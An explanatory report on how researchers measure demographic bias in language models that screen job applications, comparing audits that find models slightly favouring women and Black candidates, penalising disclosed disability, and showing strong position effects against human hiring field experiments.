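# Demographic bias in language models' judgements of job candidates, and how preference tuning and reasoning training change it

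## How language models judge candidates and how they are trained

Employers use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read job applications and help decide who gets an interview. A model shows demographic bias when its decisions depend on an applicant's race, sex, age, disability or another protected attribute, which is a characteristic that the law forbids employers to discriminate on.

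Suppose an employer advertises an office job and receives two applications that are identical except for the name, which is Emily Walsh on one and Lakisha Washington on the other. The employer gives a model the advertisement and both applications and tells it to answer "1" or "2" for the person to interview. Over many repetitions, with the order of the applications swapped half the time, a model that ignores the names should choose each woman about half the time. If it chooses Emily 550 times in 1,000, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the only other explanation is the name.

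The model produces this answer as it produces any other text. It turns the whole prompt into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation to get a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Here only the probabilities of "1" and "2" matter. The names are part of the input, so they can change those probabilities, and no separate step weighs merit without the names. A model that gives Emily a probability of 0.55 still picks Lakisha in nearly half of its runs, so a single answer does not reveal the bias.

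### What employers use models for

Employers can also use language models for tasks other than choosing between two people. A model can score each application against the job advertisement, say from 1 to 10, and the employer can then set a cut-off. Coarse scores may hide a slight preference, because Emily and Lakisha can both get an 8. A model can also rank a whole pool, either by reading all the applications at once or by sorting them on their scores or the results of many pairwise comparisons. Or it can summarise each application for a recruiter, who makes the decision. The summary can still bias that decision through what it includes and how warmly it describes the candidate.

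Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on who runs the survey and who answers it. House (2026), in *The Real Impact of AI in HR*, reports a survey of more than 1,900 human resources professionals by SHRM, the American professional body for the field. Recruiting was the most common use of AI in human resources, at 27%, and the usual tasks included CV screening and candidate matching. Among the largest organisations, 60% had adopted AI somewhere in human resources, compared with about a third of small ones. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, from CPA Practice Advisor, covers a survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing tools, in which nearly 80% of hiring managers used AI during recruitment. Both results may be right, because an individual manager can use a chatbot where the organisation has adopted nothing, but SHRM's is the safer guide to what employers do as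 a matter of policy. Both surveys cover AI in general, not only language models.

The extent of human review is harder to establish. Only 6% of the managers in the Resume Genius survey said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. But Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers with automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions at some point in the process. More than 30 employers had volunteered evidence to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of employers expected to increase their use of AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

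### How developers train the models

Training begins by having the model predict each token in a vast body of writing from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. For most leading models, the writing includes large public collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, *Monocultural Biases*, 2026). This stage rewards only a close match to what people wrote. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about jobs, qualifications and names, including associations between them in the text. It does not reliably answer questions. Given two CVs and a request to choose between them, it may continue with a third CV.

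All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers to prompts. The calculation is much the same as before, but the model now learns to match the text of a helpful assistant. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports that the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute AI2, contains 2,152,112 examples, about 5% of them on safety. If the examples discuss some groups more often or more sympathetically than others, the model can learn to do that too.

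Preference tuning teaches a language model which of two acceptable answers is better, which a single example answer can't show. People, or a model that stands in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers can then train a reward model on these comparisons to score answers, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. Both methods favour answers that raters like, and raters see only the text, so they may prefer a courteous, well-organised answer whichever candidate it recommends.

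Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a mathematics or programming task, a program checks the result, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. RLVR rewards correct answers, but only on tasks where a program can check them.

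Hiring has no such answer key. An employer would have to see both applicants do the job to know whether a model picked the better one, and it normally sees only the one it hired. Recruiters' past choices could stand in for the missing answers, but a model trained on them would learn to agree with the recruiters, including their prejudices. Developers can put recruitment questions into their SFT or preference data, but the target is still an answer that somebody wrote or liked. So none of these stages directly rewards picking the right candidate, and how a model treats Emily's and Lakisha's applications is mostly a by-product of training for other things.

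### Human employers as the comparison

An employer that stops using a model goes back to human recruiters, who also discriminate. To measure how much, economists first sent matched pairs of actors to real job interviews. But no two actors are alike in everything but race, and actors who know the purpose of a study may act differently because of it. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) avoided both problems by sending written résumés instead of actors.

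They altered real CVs from job sites to create fictitious applicants. To find names that signal race, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for names far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names that failed this check, such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not identify as Black. For each advertisement they typically sent two stronger and two weaker CVs, and randomly gave a Black-sounding name to one of the stronger and one of the weaker. They sent nearly 5,000 CVs in response to over 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago.

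Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 CVs to get one callback, and applicants with Black-sounding names about 15. A white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience did. Stronger CVs drew nearly 30% more callbacks than weaker ones when the name sounded white, but the gain was smaller when the name sounded Black, so the racial gap was wider among stronger CVs.

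Later work usually expresses such results as a ratio, which is the callback rate of the group in question divided by that of the comparison group, so 1 means equal treatment. For Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the ratio is about 0.67. In *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021) pooled 306 such experiments from 169 studies, dated 2005 to 2020, with over 900,000 fictitious applications in total. Their estimates changed slightly in the 2023 journal version. The later ratios, which Wang and colleagues use as their human benchmark, are 1.04 for women against men, 0.68 for Black applicants and 0.59 for applicants with a disability. According to *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a review by economists at Ghent University, older applicants, typically around 50, receive about 34% fewer positive responses than applicants of around 30.

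*Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) compared hiring and rental experiments from 2000 to 2024 and found that the racial and ethnic gap was about 15% larger in hiring.

The Ghent review describes experiments in which men did better in male-dominated trades and women did better in female-dominated ones. Much of this difference cancels out in the average, so the figure of 1.04 for women does not mean that employers everywhere slightly favour them. For disability, an impairment may limit someone in a job for reasons that the advertisement doesn't mention, in which case part of the gap is not discrimination.

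For race, how a model compares with human employers depends heavily on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of 24 American field experiments, in which white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants (a Black-to-white ratio of roughly 0.73), and a large experiment on Fortune 500 firms, with a ratio of roughly 0.91. A model that selected Black applicants 10% less often than white applicants would have a ratio of 0.90, which would look like a great improvement on 0.68 but no improvement on 0.91.

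A callback also differs from a model's choice, because an employer can call both applicants or neither, while a model told to answer "1" or "2" must reject one of them. Comparisons between people and models therefore show the direction of a bias more reliably than its exact size.

### Two meanings of bias

All these experiments measure whether employers treat equal applicants differently. People also use "bias" to mean unequal outcomes, where one group gets fewer interviews than another for whatever reason, and either kind of bias can occur without the other.

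Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses to their CVs at random and found that applicants from wealthier, better-educated or whiter neighbourhoods got more callbacks. Black applicants gained no more from such an address than white applicants did. Suppose an employer ignores names and interviews everyone from the wealthier neighbourhoods, where 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants live. Black applicants then get half as many interviews, a ratio of 0.5, even though changing the name on any application would not change the employer's decision.

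Conversely, an employer could equalise the number of interviews by favouring Black applicants just enough to offset the effect of address, producing equal outcomes through unequal treatment. Fixing one kind of bias can therefore create the other, and the law has separate tests for them.

Experiments on language models mostly look for unequal treatment, because it is easier to isolate than unequal outcomes. Researchers create a counterfactual pair, two versions of an application that differ only in a signal of group membership, and compare the model's responses. This method cannot show whether a model's shortlists would be balanced in a real pool, where qualifications, career gaps and addresses differ between groups. It also involves a value judgement. Bone and colleagues, who compare callback rates between such versions, state that their measure assumes equality between groups is desirable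 in hiring.

### What post-training might do

One could reasonably expect post-training to remove bias. A base model learns to predict human writing, which contains human prejudice, and in post-training developers can correct this with chosen examples and with raters who object to discrimination. If so, a base model's ratios for Black and disabled applicants should be well below 1, like those of employers in the field experiments, and post-training should bring them closer to 1.

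The rival expectation is that post-training adds new preferences. Examples and ratings that teach a model to speak respectfully of disadvantaged groups may make it pay more attention to group membership when it compares two CVs, rather than teach it to disregard membership. The base model would then be fairly close to 1 and the post-trained model further from 1, perhaps in favour of groups that human employers reject and perhaps against groups that the training data neglects.

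Earlier research offers some evidence that both the text-prediction stage and later training affect bias. Bone and colleagues cite audits in which models discriminated against women and others in which the pattern was reversed. They note that Nghiem and colleagues (2024) suggested alignment training, meaning post-training towards human norms and preferences, as the reason for this inconsistency. They also cite Itzhak and colleagues (2025), who traced language models' biases chiefly to the text-prediction stage and found that instruction tuning played a secondary role.

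An audit of a finished model cannot show which stage of training produced a bias, since a ratio of 1.08 or 0.94 could come from any of them. Finding out requires testing the base model and the post-trained model on the same applications. Even then, the comparison can mislead, since a base model that can barely tell a strong CV from a weak one may treat groups alike only because it responds to very little in the application. The answer may also differ between groups. For example, post-training could correct a prejudice about race and introduce one about age.

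## How the bias is measured

Researchers can use counterfactual pairs to test language models much as economists test employers. A model can judge the same pair of applications thousands of times with no memory of earlier rounds, so these tests can detect much smaller differences than experiments on employers can.

### A counterfactual test, step by step

Researchers begin with a job advertisement and some applications for it. Bone and colleagues drew job titles, degrees, universities and skills at random from large collections of real vacancies and career profiles, so that each candidate was plausible for the occupation but not a copy of a real person. Wang and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation requires. They gave each invented candidate an exact number of years of education and experience, a grade average and a set of skill levels, then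 used GPT-4o to turn these into CV text without names or pronouns. The analyst can later use these numbers to determine exactly how much stronger one candidate is than another.

Bone and colleagues used names to signal race and sex, and a graduation date to signal age. They altered one candidate in each pair, creating eight versions to cover every combination of Black or white, male or female, and younger or older. Wang and colleagues instead added a short block near the top of each CV that stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status beside a declaration of the right to work. Names don't signal disability, so testing for disability bias requires a statement like this or some other clue in the text.

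Everything else stays the same, including the rival. If the version named Lakisha competes against an engineer with ten years' experience, so must the version named Emily. The order of the two applications must also be balanced, because many models tend to favour either the first or the second. Bone and colleagues ran each version 20 times, with the altered candidate first in half of the runs. With ten pairs of candidates in each of 76 occupations, that came to 121,600 answers per model.

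### From choices to a number

The simplest measure of bias is the difference between two callback rates:

callback rate = trials in which the model chooses the candidate ÷ all trials

difference = callback rate as Lakisha − callback rate as Emily

If the model chooses the candidate in 9 of 20 trials when she is named Lakisha and in 11 of 20 when she is named Emily, the difference is 45% − 55% = −10 percentage points. One such result means little, because with 20 trials per name, chance alone often produces a gap of 15 points. Bone and colleagues therefore averaged over all 760 pairs, using a regression that also adjusted for the occupation and for how well each candidate's title, degree and skills matched the advertisement.

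Wang and colleagues could not simply subtract one rate from another, because the two candidates in their pairs differed in qualifications as well as in group. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each difference between candidates A and B shifts the odds of choosing A. Leaving out the terms for race and disability, which work in the same way as the one for sex, their equation is:

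log (P(A) ÷ P(B)) = β × sex difference + weights × qualification differences + λ × order difference

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses A. The sex difference is 1 if A is a woman and B a man, −1 if A is a man and B a woman, and 0 if they are the same sex. When the candidates have equal qualifications and order has no effect, only the first term remains, and β is the log discrimination ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the woman's chance of being chosen to the man's. Zero means equal treatment, and a positive number means that the model favours women.

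Across 20 post-trained models, Wang and colleagues estimated β for women at 0.119. Two steps turn that back into choices:

P(woman) ÷ P(man) = e^0.119 = 1.126

P(woman) = 1.126 ÷ (1 + 1.126) = 0.53

In 100 choices between a woman and a man who are otherwise equal, the models pick the woman 53 times and the man 47 times. They therefore pick women 13% more often than men, which is a lead of 6 percentage points, or a gain of 3 points over an even chance. For small coefficients, dividing by four gives the gain over an even chance. The regression also has a coefficient for each qualification. The coefficient for a year of education is 0.122, so in these models being a woman counts for about as much as one more year of education.

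Comparing numbers across studies requires knowing each study's design, because the same strength of preference can produce gaps of different sizes. A coefficient of 0.119 produces a gap of 6 points when a man and a woman compete directly, but about 3 points in the design of Bone and colleagues, where each version of a candidate competes against the same rival.

The coefficient's effect also depends on how closely matched the candidates are. If a woman's weaker qualifications give her a 12% chance of being chosen over a particular female rival, the coefficient raises her chance to only about 13% against a man with the same qualifications as that rival. Most experiments use closely matched candidates, where a bias can affect the outcome most. They also need many choices, about 1,100 to tell a shift from 50% to 53% apart from chance.

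### How the question changes the answer

The same model can look biased or unbiased depending on what it is asked to do with the CVs. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models in several formats, using ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, all written by language models. In the main experiment, a model read a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and named the more qualified candidate. It then repeated the task with the names swapped, so men's and women's names appeared equally often on each CV and in each position in the prompt.

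The 22 models chose the woman in 56.9% of roughly 30,700 decisions, and every model favoured women. On the logarithmic scale, 56.9% is 0.28, more than twice the average that Wang and colleagues found. Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones. Women led in every profession, although their lead among carpenters could have been due to chance. The lead tended to be larger in professions that employ more women. When Rozado added a line giving each candidate's gender, the share of women chosen rose to 58.9%. Candidates with pronouns after their name ("he/him" for men, "she/her" for women) won 53.0% of choices against candidates without them.

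Rozado then replaced the names with labels, "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman. The models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. They were favouring the letter A, since nothing indicated which candidate was the man. When Rozado alternated the letters between men and women, every model chose the two sexes about equally often. This is good evidence that the names, and nothing else in the CVs, caused the women's lead in the main experiment.

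Women's lead almost disappeared when the models rated each CV alone on a scale from 1 to 10. Their average rating was 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no single model showed a statistically significant gap. If the models had always picked the CV with the higher rating, a gap that small would have given women about 52% or 53% of the choices, so comparing CVs directly seems to have widened the lead. One plausible reason is that two CVs can tie on a coarse scale, but a model that must pick one has to find some difference between them and may use the name. An employer that tests its model only on ratings could therefore miss bias that appears when the model compares finalists.

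The order of the CVs affected the models' choices more than the names did. The models chose the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first position and one significantly favoured the second. The average effect of position is 0.55 in log-odds, about twice the size of the preference for women. If the two effects add up, the models choose a woman over an equally qualified man about 70% of the time when she is listed first and about 43% when she is listed second, so an audit that always listed the man first would conclude that the models discriminate against women.

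Wang and colleagues found almost no order effect on average in a set of mostly newer models. Opposite effects in different models could still cancel out in that average, so researchers still need to randomise the order.

Letting a model decline to choose also changes the result. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of equally qualified candidates and allowed the models to abstain. On applications for software engineering jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 95% of the pairs, which left little room for bias. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, Claude Sonnet 4 chose candidates from different demographic groups at noticeably different rates, while GPT-5 showed hardly any difference.

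Even the wording of the instructions can affect the result. When a person rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B's abstention rate on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%. Most of the other models changed less. Measured bias therefore depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so comparisons between models or training stages have to use the same task and prompt.

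### Noise and fragile rankings

A model can also give different answers to exactly the same question. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured this variation before looking for bias. They took 572 real CVs without names, from 11 occupations, and had four models score each one against a job description for its occupation, using a prompt that did not mention fairness. The models answered seven questions on topics such as skills, experience and seniority, and a fixed formula combined the answers into a score out of 100.

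Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are language models that write out their answers. The other two, JEV and Laya, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each model scored the unchanged CVs seven times. The researchers averaged the seven scores to get a reference list of the top five in each occupation, then calculated what share of those five was missing from the top five of a single run. The share was 29.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 18.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Their lists varied between runs partly because the GPT models give coarser scores than the decision models, with more ties at the cut-off, and partly because OpenAI does not let users reduce the models' randomness while they reason.

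To test for bias, the researchers added one line to the top of a CV, either stating the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin or giving a name that signalled it. They then re-scored that CV, left the other CVs' scores unchanged, and checked whether it kept its place.

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | JEV | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of one CV's score across runs (standard deviation, in points) | 4.11 | 1.43 | 0.50 | 0 |
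| Top-five places that changed on identical input | 29.6% | 18.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Top-five places lost after adding a demographic line | 24.5–50.0% | 3.7–14.8% | 0–8.2% | 11.8–23.5% |

The last two rows are only roughly comparable, because a repeat run also re-scores all the other candidates. Still, for both GPT models, adding a demographic signal changed the shortlist about as much as, or less than, running the model again.

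Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores or ranks. JEV showed significant effects, but all were tiny. The largest effect on its scores was 0.37 points out of 100. A woman's name raised the score by 0.16 points compared with a man's, and an Asian name lowered it by 0.11 points compared with a white one.

GPT-6 Luna's estimates were about as large as JEV's. Stating that a candidate was a woman raised the score Luna gave by 0.33 points and the score JEV gave by 0.12, but only JEV's result was statistically significant. These results therefore don't show that JEV is biased and the GPT models are not.

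Luna's scores are noisier than JEV's, so small effects are harder to detect. A CV's score from Luna typically moves by 4.11 points between runs, and the difference between two such scores moves by about 5.8. Averaging over 572 CVs reduces this to about 0.24, which gives a margin of error of roughly half a point either way, so an effect of 0.33 can't be distinguished from noise. The same calculation for JEV gives a margin of about 0.06, so an effect of 0.12 is detectable. Because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, Luna would need about 68 runs for every one of JEV's to reach the same precision.

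The null result makes a gap of several points in either GPT model very unlikely. For a single applicant judged by Luna, random variation between runs matters far more than a gap of a third of a point. But this variation affects every group alike and tends to even out over many applications, while a bias shifts the same group's scores in the same direction each time. A noisy model can therefore have a real bias that a test of ordinary size misses.

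Consistent scores can also give a misleading measure of bias. Laya gave identical scores in all seven runs, yet adding almost any line at the top of a CV, including one that labelled the candidate white or male, lowered its rank by one or two places on average. An auditor who compared only the original CV with the version labelled "Female" would have attributed the drop to gender, when it was mostly due to the extra line.

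*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of fragility in an earlier stage of recruitment. Employers can use embedding models to narrow a large pool of CVs before a language model or a recruiter reads them. These models turn each CV and the job advertisement into lists of numbers, then rank the CVs by how similar their lists are to the advertisement's. The researchers ranked 525 synthetic and 1,175 real CVs against 154 advertisements, changed the name on a highly ranked CV to suggest another race or sex, and checked whether it stayed near the top. On the synthetic CVs, the four models dropped an average of 46% of the top five CVs from the top five after the name change.

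The controls weaken the case that this is severe discrimination. Replacing a white woman's name with another, similarly common white woman's name changed the rankings about as much as changing the race or sex did. Adding ten small typing errors or replacing line breaks with spaces also pushed candidates out of the top five, though in most models these changes mattered less than names. One Mistral model dropped 73% of its top five because of the spacing alone. The effects were smaller on the real CVs, which were less uniform.

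These figures are high partly because the measure starts with CVs in the top five, which can only stay or fall, so anything that disturbs the ranking pushes some of them out. Comparing the two directions of name change gives better evidence of bias. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed out 63% of the top-five CVs, while changing a woman's to a man's pushed out 28%. If the rankings were just unstable, both changes would push out about the same share, so a gap this wide suggests that the model ranked women lower. With the other three models, changing a woman's name to a man's pushed out more CVs than the reverse.

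Language models are also sensitive to presentation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote the CVs of 102 invented candidates as paragraphs, in more polished prose, with padding, or with the jumbled layout that file conversion can cause. An automatic check rejected any version that changed the facts. Small open models from several developers then scored each CV separately. The rewrites changed the results of between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons between two candidates, including changes from a tie to a win.

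Chen and Xiao tested older models with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the rates for leading models may well be lower. But the same problem arises for any test. If applicants from one group more often use a template that converts badly, a model that is shown no names can still reject more of them.

### What names and labels bring with them

Seshadri and colleagues point out that a name can suggest age, social class and region as well as race and sex, and Ul Haq and colleagues add nationality. If a model rates Lakisha below Emily, it may be responding to race, to a guess about her parents' income, or to how rarely the name appears beside the job title in its training data. The result for the applicant is the same in each case, but the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the model, because training it to disregard race may do nothing about class.

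Researchers use many names so that the quirks of any one name average out. Bone and colleagues used about 500 full names per group, made by combining 19 first names with 26 surnames. They argued that another explanation would have to fit all 500, but this is weaker evidence than the number suggests because the same few names recur. The surnames for white candidates include Yoder and Stoltzfus, which are common among the Amish, and those for Black candidates include Muhammad, Pierre and Francois, which may suggest a religion or a country of origin. Their list of Black men's first names also includes Maurice, one of the names that failed Bertrand and Mullainathan's check. Seshadri and colleagues gave every candidate the surname Williams, which removes one source of confusion but weakens the signal. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names for most groups, so their results for names depend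 heavily on which names they chose.

Graduation dates have a similar flaw as a signal of age, because changing the date also changes how the candidate's career looks. Someone who graduated in 1991 and is a project engineer in 2026 has taken much longer to reach that position than someone who graduated in 2015, and a recruiter might read that as slower progress without considering age. Still, most readers of a real CV would work out an applicant's age from the graduation date, so the test matches what older applicants face.

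An explicit label such as "Ethnicity: Black or African American" avoids these confusions because it doesn't also signal class or country of birth. Labels also let researchers test disability in the same way as race. But few American applicants write their race on a CV, and even fewer state that they have no disability. Such a line draws attention to the attribute, and the model may respond as if it is being tested for fairness. Rozado notes, however, that a gender field is customary in some countries, including China, Japan and South Korea.

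Names and explicit labels do not always give the same result. For JEV, stating that a candidate was Asian had almost no effect, while an Asian name lowered the score slightly. In Rozado's experiment, the label strengthened an effect that names already had. Castleman and colleagues added cues more explicit than a name but less explicit than a label, namely awards and memberships, such as a prize from a professional association for Black engineers. Most models then abstained less often from choosing between equal candidates than when only the names differed. A finding is more convincing if it holds for both names and labels than if it holds for only one.

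### Equal treatment and choosing well

Castleman and colleagues separately measured whether a model chooses the better candidate, which they call validity. They did so because a model that chose at random would pass all the bias tests, but would be useless to the employer and unfair to the stronger candidate. A model could also always choose the better candidate and still favour one group when two candidates were equal.

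Hiring has no answer key, so the researchers built pairs of CVs for which the correct judgement is known. They took the required and preferred qualifications from real job descriptions and had a language model write a CV that met every requirement. They then made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications. The stronger candidate has everything the other has and more, so should win however an employer weighs each qualification. For pairs that should tie, the researchers reworded the same CV and added different demographic signals.

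When one candidate had three more qualifications than the other, most of the nine models chose the better candidate over 95% of the time. Accuracy was much lower when the difference was only one qualification. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model, was right in about 90% of cases, GPT-5 in about 87% and Llama 3.3 70B in fewer than half. In most of the errors, the model abstained rather than choosing the weaker candidate. Abstaining does less harm if a recruiter then reviews the pair, but many employers need a ranking and will not allow abstentions.

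Results for Llama 3.3 70B show why the two properties need separate tests. The model abstained on 96% of equally qualified pairs for software engineering jobs. But it also abstained on about a quarter of the pairs where one candidate was clearly better, so much of its apparent fairness came from a general tendency to abstain.

The more recent models in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues did not do well either when tested on existing CVs and labels. On 1,759 pairings of a CV with a job description, each labelled as a fit or not, GPT-6 Luna scored a suitable CV above an unsuitable one about 65% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol about 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, since two careful recruiters could disagree about what counts as a potential fit. Laya, the model with perfectly repeatable scores, ranked the suitable CV higher 52% of the time, which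 was not reliably better than guessing.

The constructed pairs cover only cases where one candidate has all of the other's qualifications and more, and they treat every listed qualification as relevant to the job. Real finalists usually have different strengths. One might have a better degree, for example, and the other three more years in the trade. There is no agreed right choice between such candidates, so researchers can measure whether changing the name changes the model's choice, but they cannot check whether the choice was right.

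## Which candidates current models favour

Recent audits mostly find that language models slightly favour women over men and, less consistently, Black candidates over white ones. There are exceptions to both patterns, and the same model can favour men in one audit and women in another. Candidates who disclose a disability do worse than those who say they have none. The few results on age are inconsistent.

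### From white names to Black names

Some earlier audits found the opposite. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. They added names to more than 500 public CVs from nine occupations and examined the 10% that each model ranked as most similar to each job advertisement. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In every test that compared Black men's names with white men's, the models favoured the white men's names.

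These percentages show how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was. The result for race also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had picked white names about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black names, to match the two groups' shares of the US population. When they used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. The first comparison is closer to what real applicants face, but the second is better evidence about race itself, and it suggests the models were penalising rare names.

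*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 chat models released between 2023 and 2026. The study used about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex but different names. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, seeing one candidate at a time along with the employer, job title, location and date, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

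GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, called back candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. All 13 later models called back candidates with Black names more often, by between 0.14 and 3.01 points. Nine of these gaps were statistically significant, and seven remained so after correction for the number of tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with results for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

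Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 percentage points a field experiment found within Fortune 500 employers. But because GPT-3.5 approved 91% of candidates, its relative gap is smaller, with a Black-to-white ratio of positive responses of about 0.98, compared with 0.91 for those employers. The disparity is larger when measured by rejections, since GPT-3.5 rejected Black names about a quarter more often than white ones.

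The name made no difference in most pairs. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it favoured the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave different answers in only 2.3% of pairs, but it favoured the Black name in nearly two thirds of those.

The evidence for a change over time is weaker than the evidence about current models, because the audit includes only one model from 2023. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and the models did not move steadily towards neutrality. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black names by 0.61 points (GPT-4o-mini) and then to no clear gap (GPT-5.4-mini). But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, favoured Black names by 1.60 points, more than any other model except Llama 3.1 8B.

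The race and gender gaps are correlated across models, but almost entirely because of GPT-3.5. Among the other 12 models with both results, the correlation is about zero. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women but no clear gap by race. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names and a modest one in favour of women. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for Gao and colleagues' suggestion that post-training pushed models towards Black and female candidates together.

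### Race and sex in combination

A single result for all Black candidates can hide a difference between Black men and Black women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, give scores out of 100 to about 361,000 invented CVs with randomised names and qualifications.

All five models gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80 (about 35% of applicants), the bias would raise a Black woman's chance of an interview by 1.7 percentage points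 and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

These scores put Black women 0.16 points ahead of white women and Black men 0.30 points behind white men. Averaged over both sexes, Black candidates were 0.07 points behind, so an audit of race alone would have found almost no gap. Gao and colleagues report racial gaps for men and women combined, so their results do not rule out a penalty for Black men in newer models.

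Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested eight models on the CVs and recorded interview answers of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex, and asked the models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones, though Mistral's models showed smaller gaps.

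The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded prompts, with an instruction to follow anti-discrimination rules, and with CVs alone, and the pattern remained each time. It also remained when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, which makes it less likely that the model was trying to match teachers to pupils by race. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), describes the advantage for women and non-white candidates as slight and suggests post-training as the cause, but only as a hypothesis. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models*, the published study covered 11 models, and the differences were often just a few percentage points.

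### Models that favour men, and for which jobs

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six small open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each advertisement, the model chose between two equally qualified applicants, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", without seeing CVs. They also reversed the order of the two titles.

To compare pay, the researchers took the probability that each model gave to "Ms." and moved the cut-off until women received half of the callbacks. They then compared the advertised pay for jobs where women got the callback with the pay for jobs where men did.

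| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, order reversed | Pay in women's jobs compared with men's, at equal callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 57% lower |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 13% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 9% lower |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 9% lower |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 16% higher |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 48% lower |

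Only three of the six models favoured men in the original order, although the abstract says that most of them tend to. One of those three, Ministral, seems to have picked whichever title came first. Only Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 favoured men in both orders.

The pay results support the other half of the abstract's claim, that men did better in higher-paid jobs. Five of the six models gave women the lower-paid jobs, including Gemma 2, which chose women far more often overall. Occupation explains much of this. Llama 3.1 chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. It showed no pay gap among similar jobs in the same occupation.

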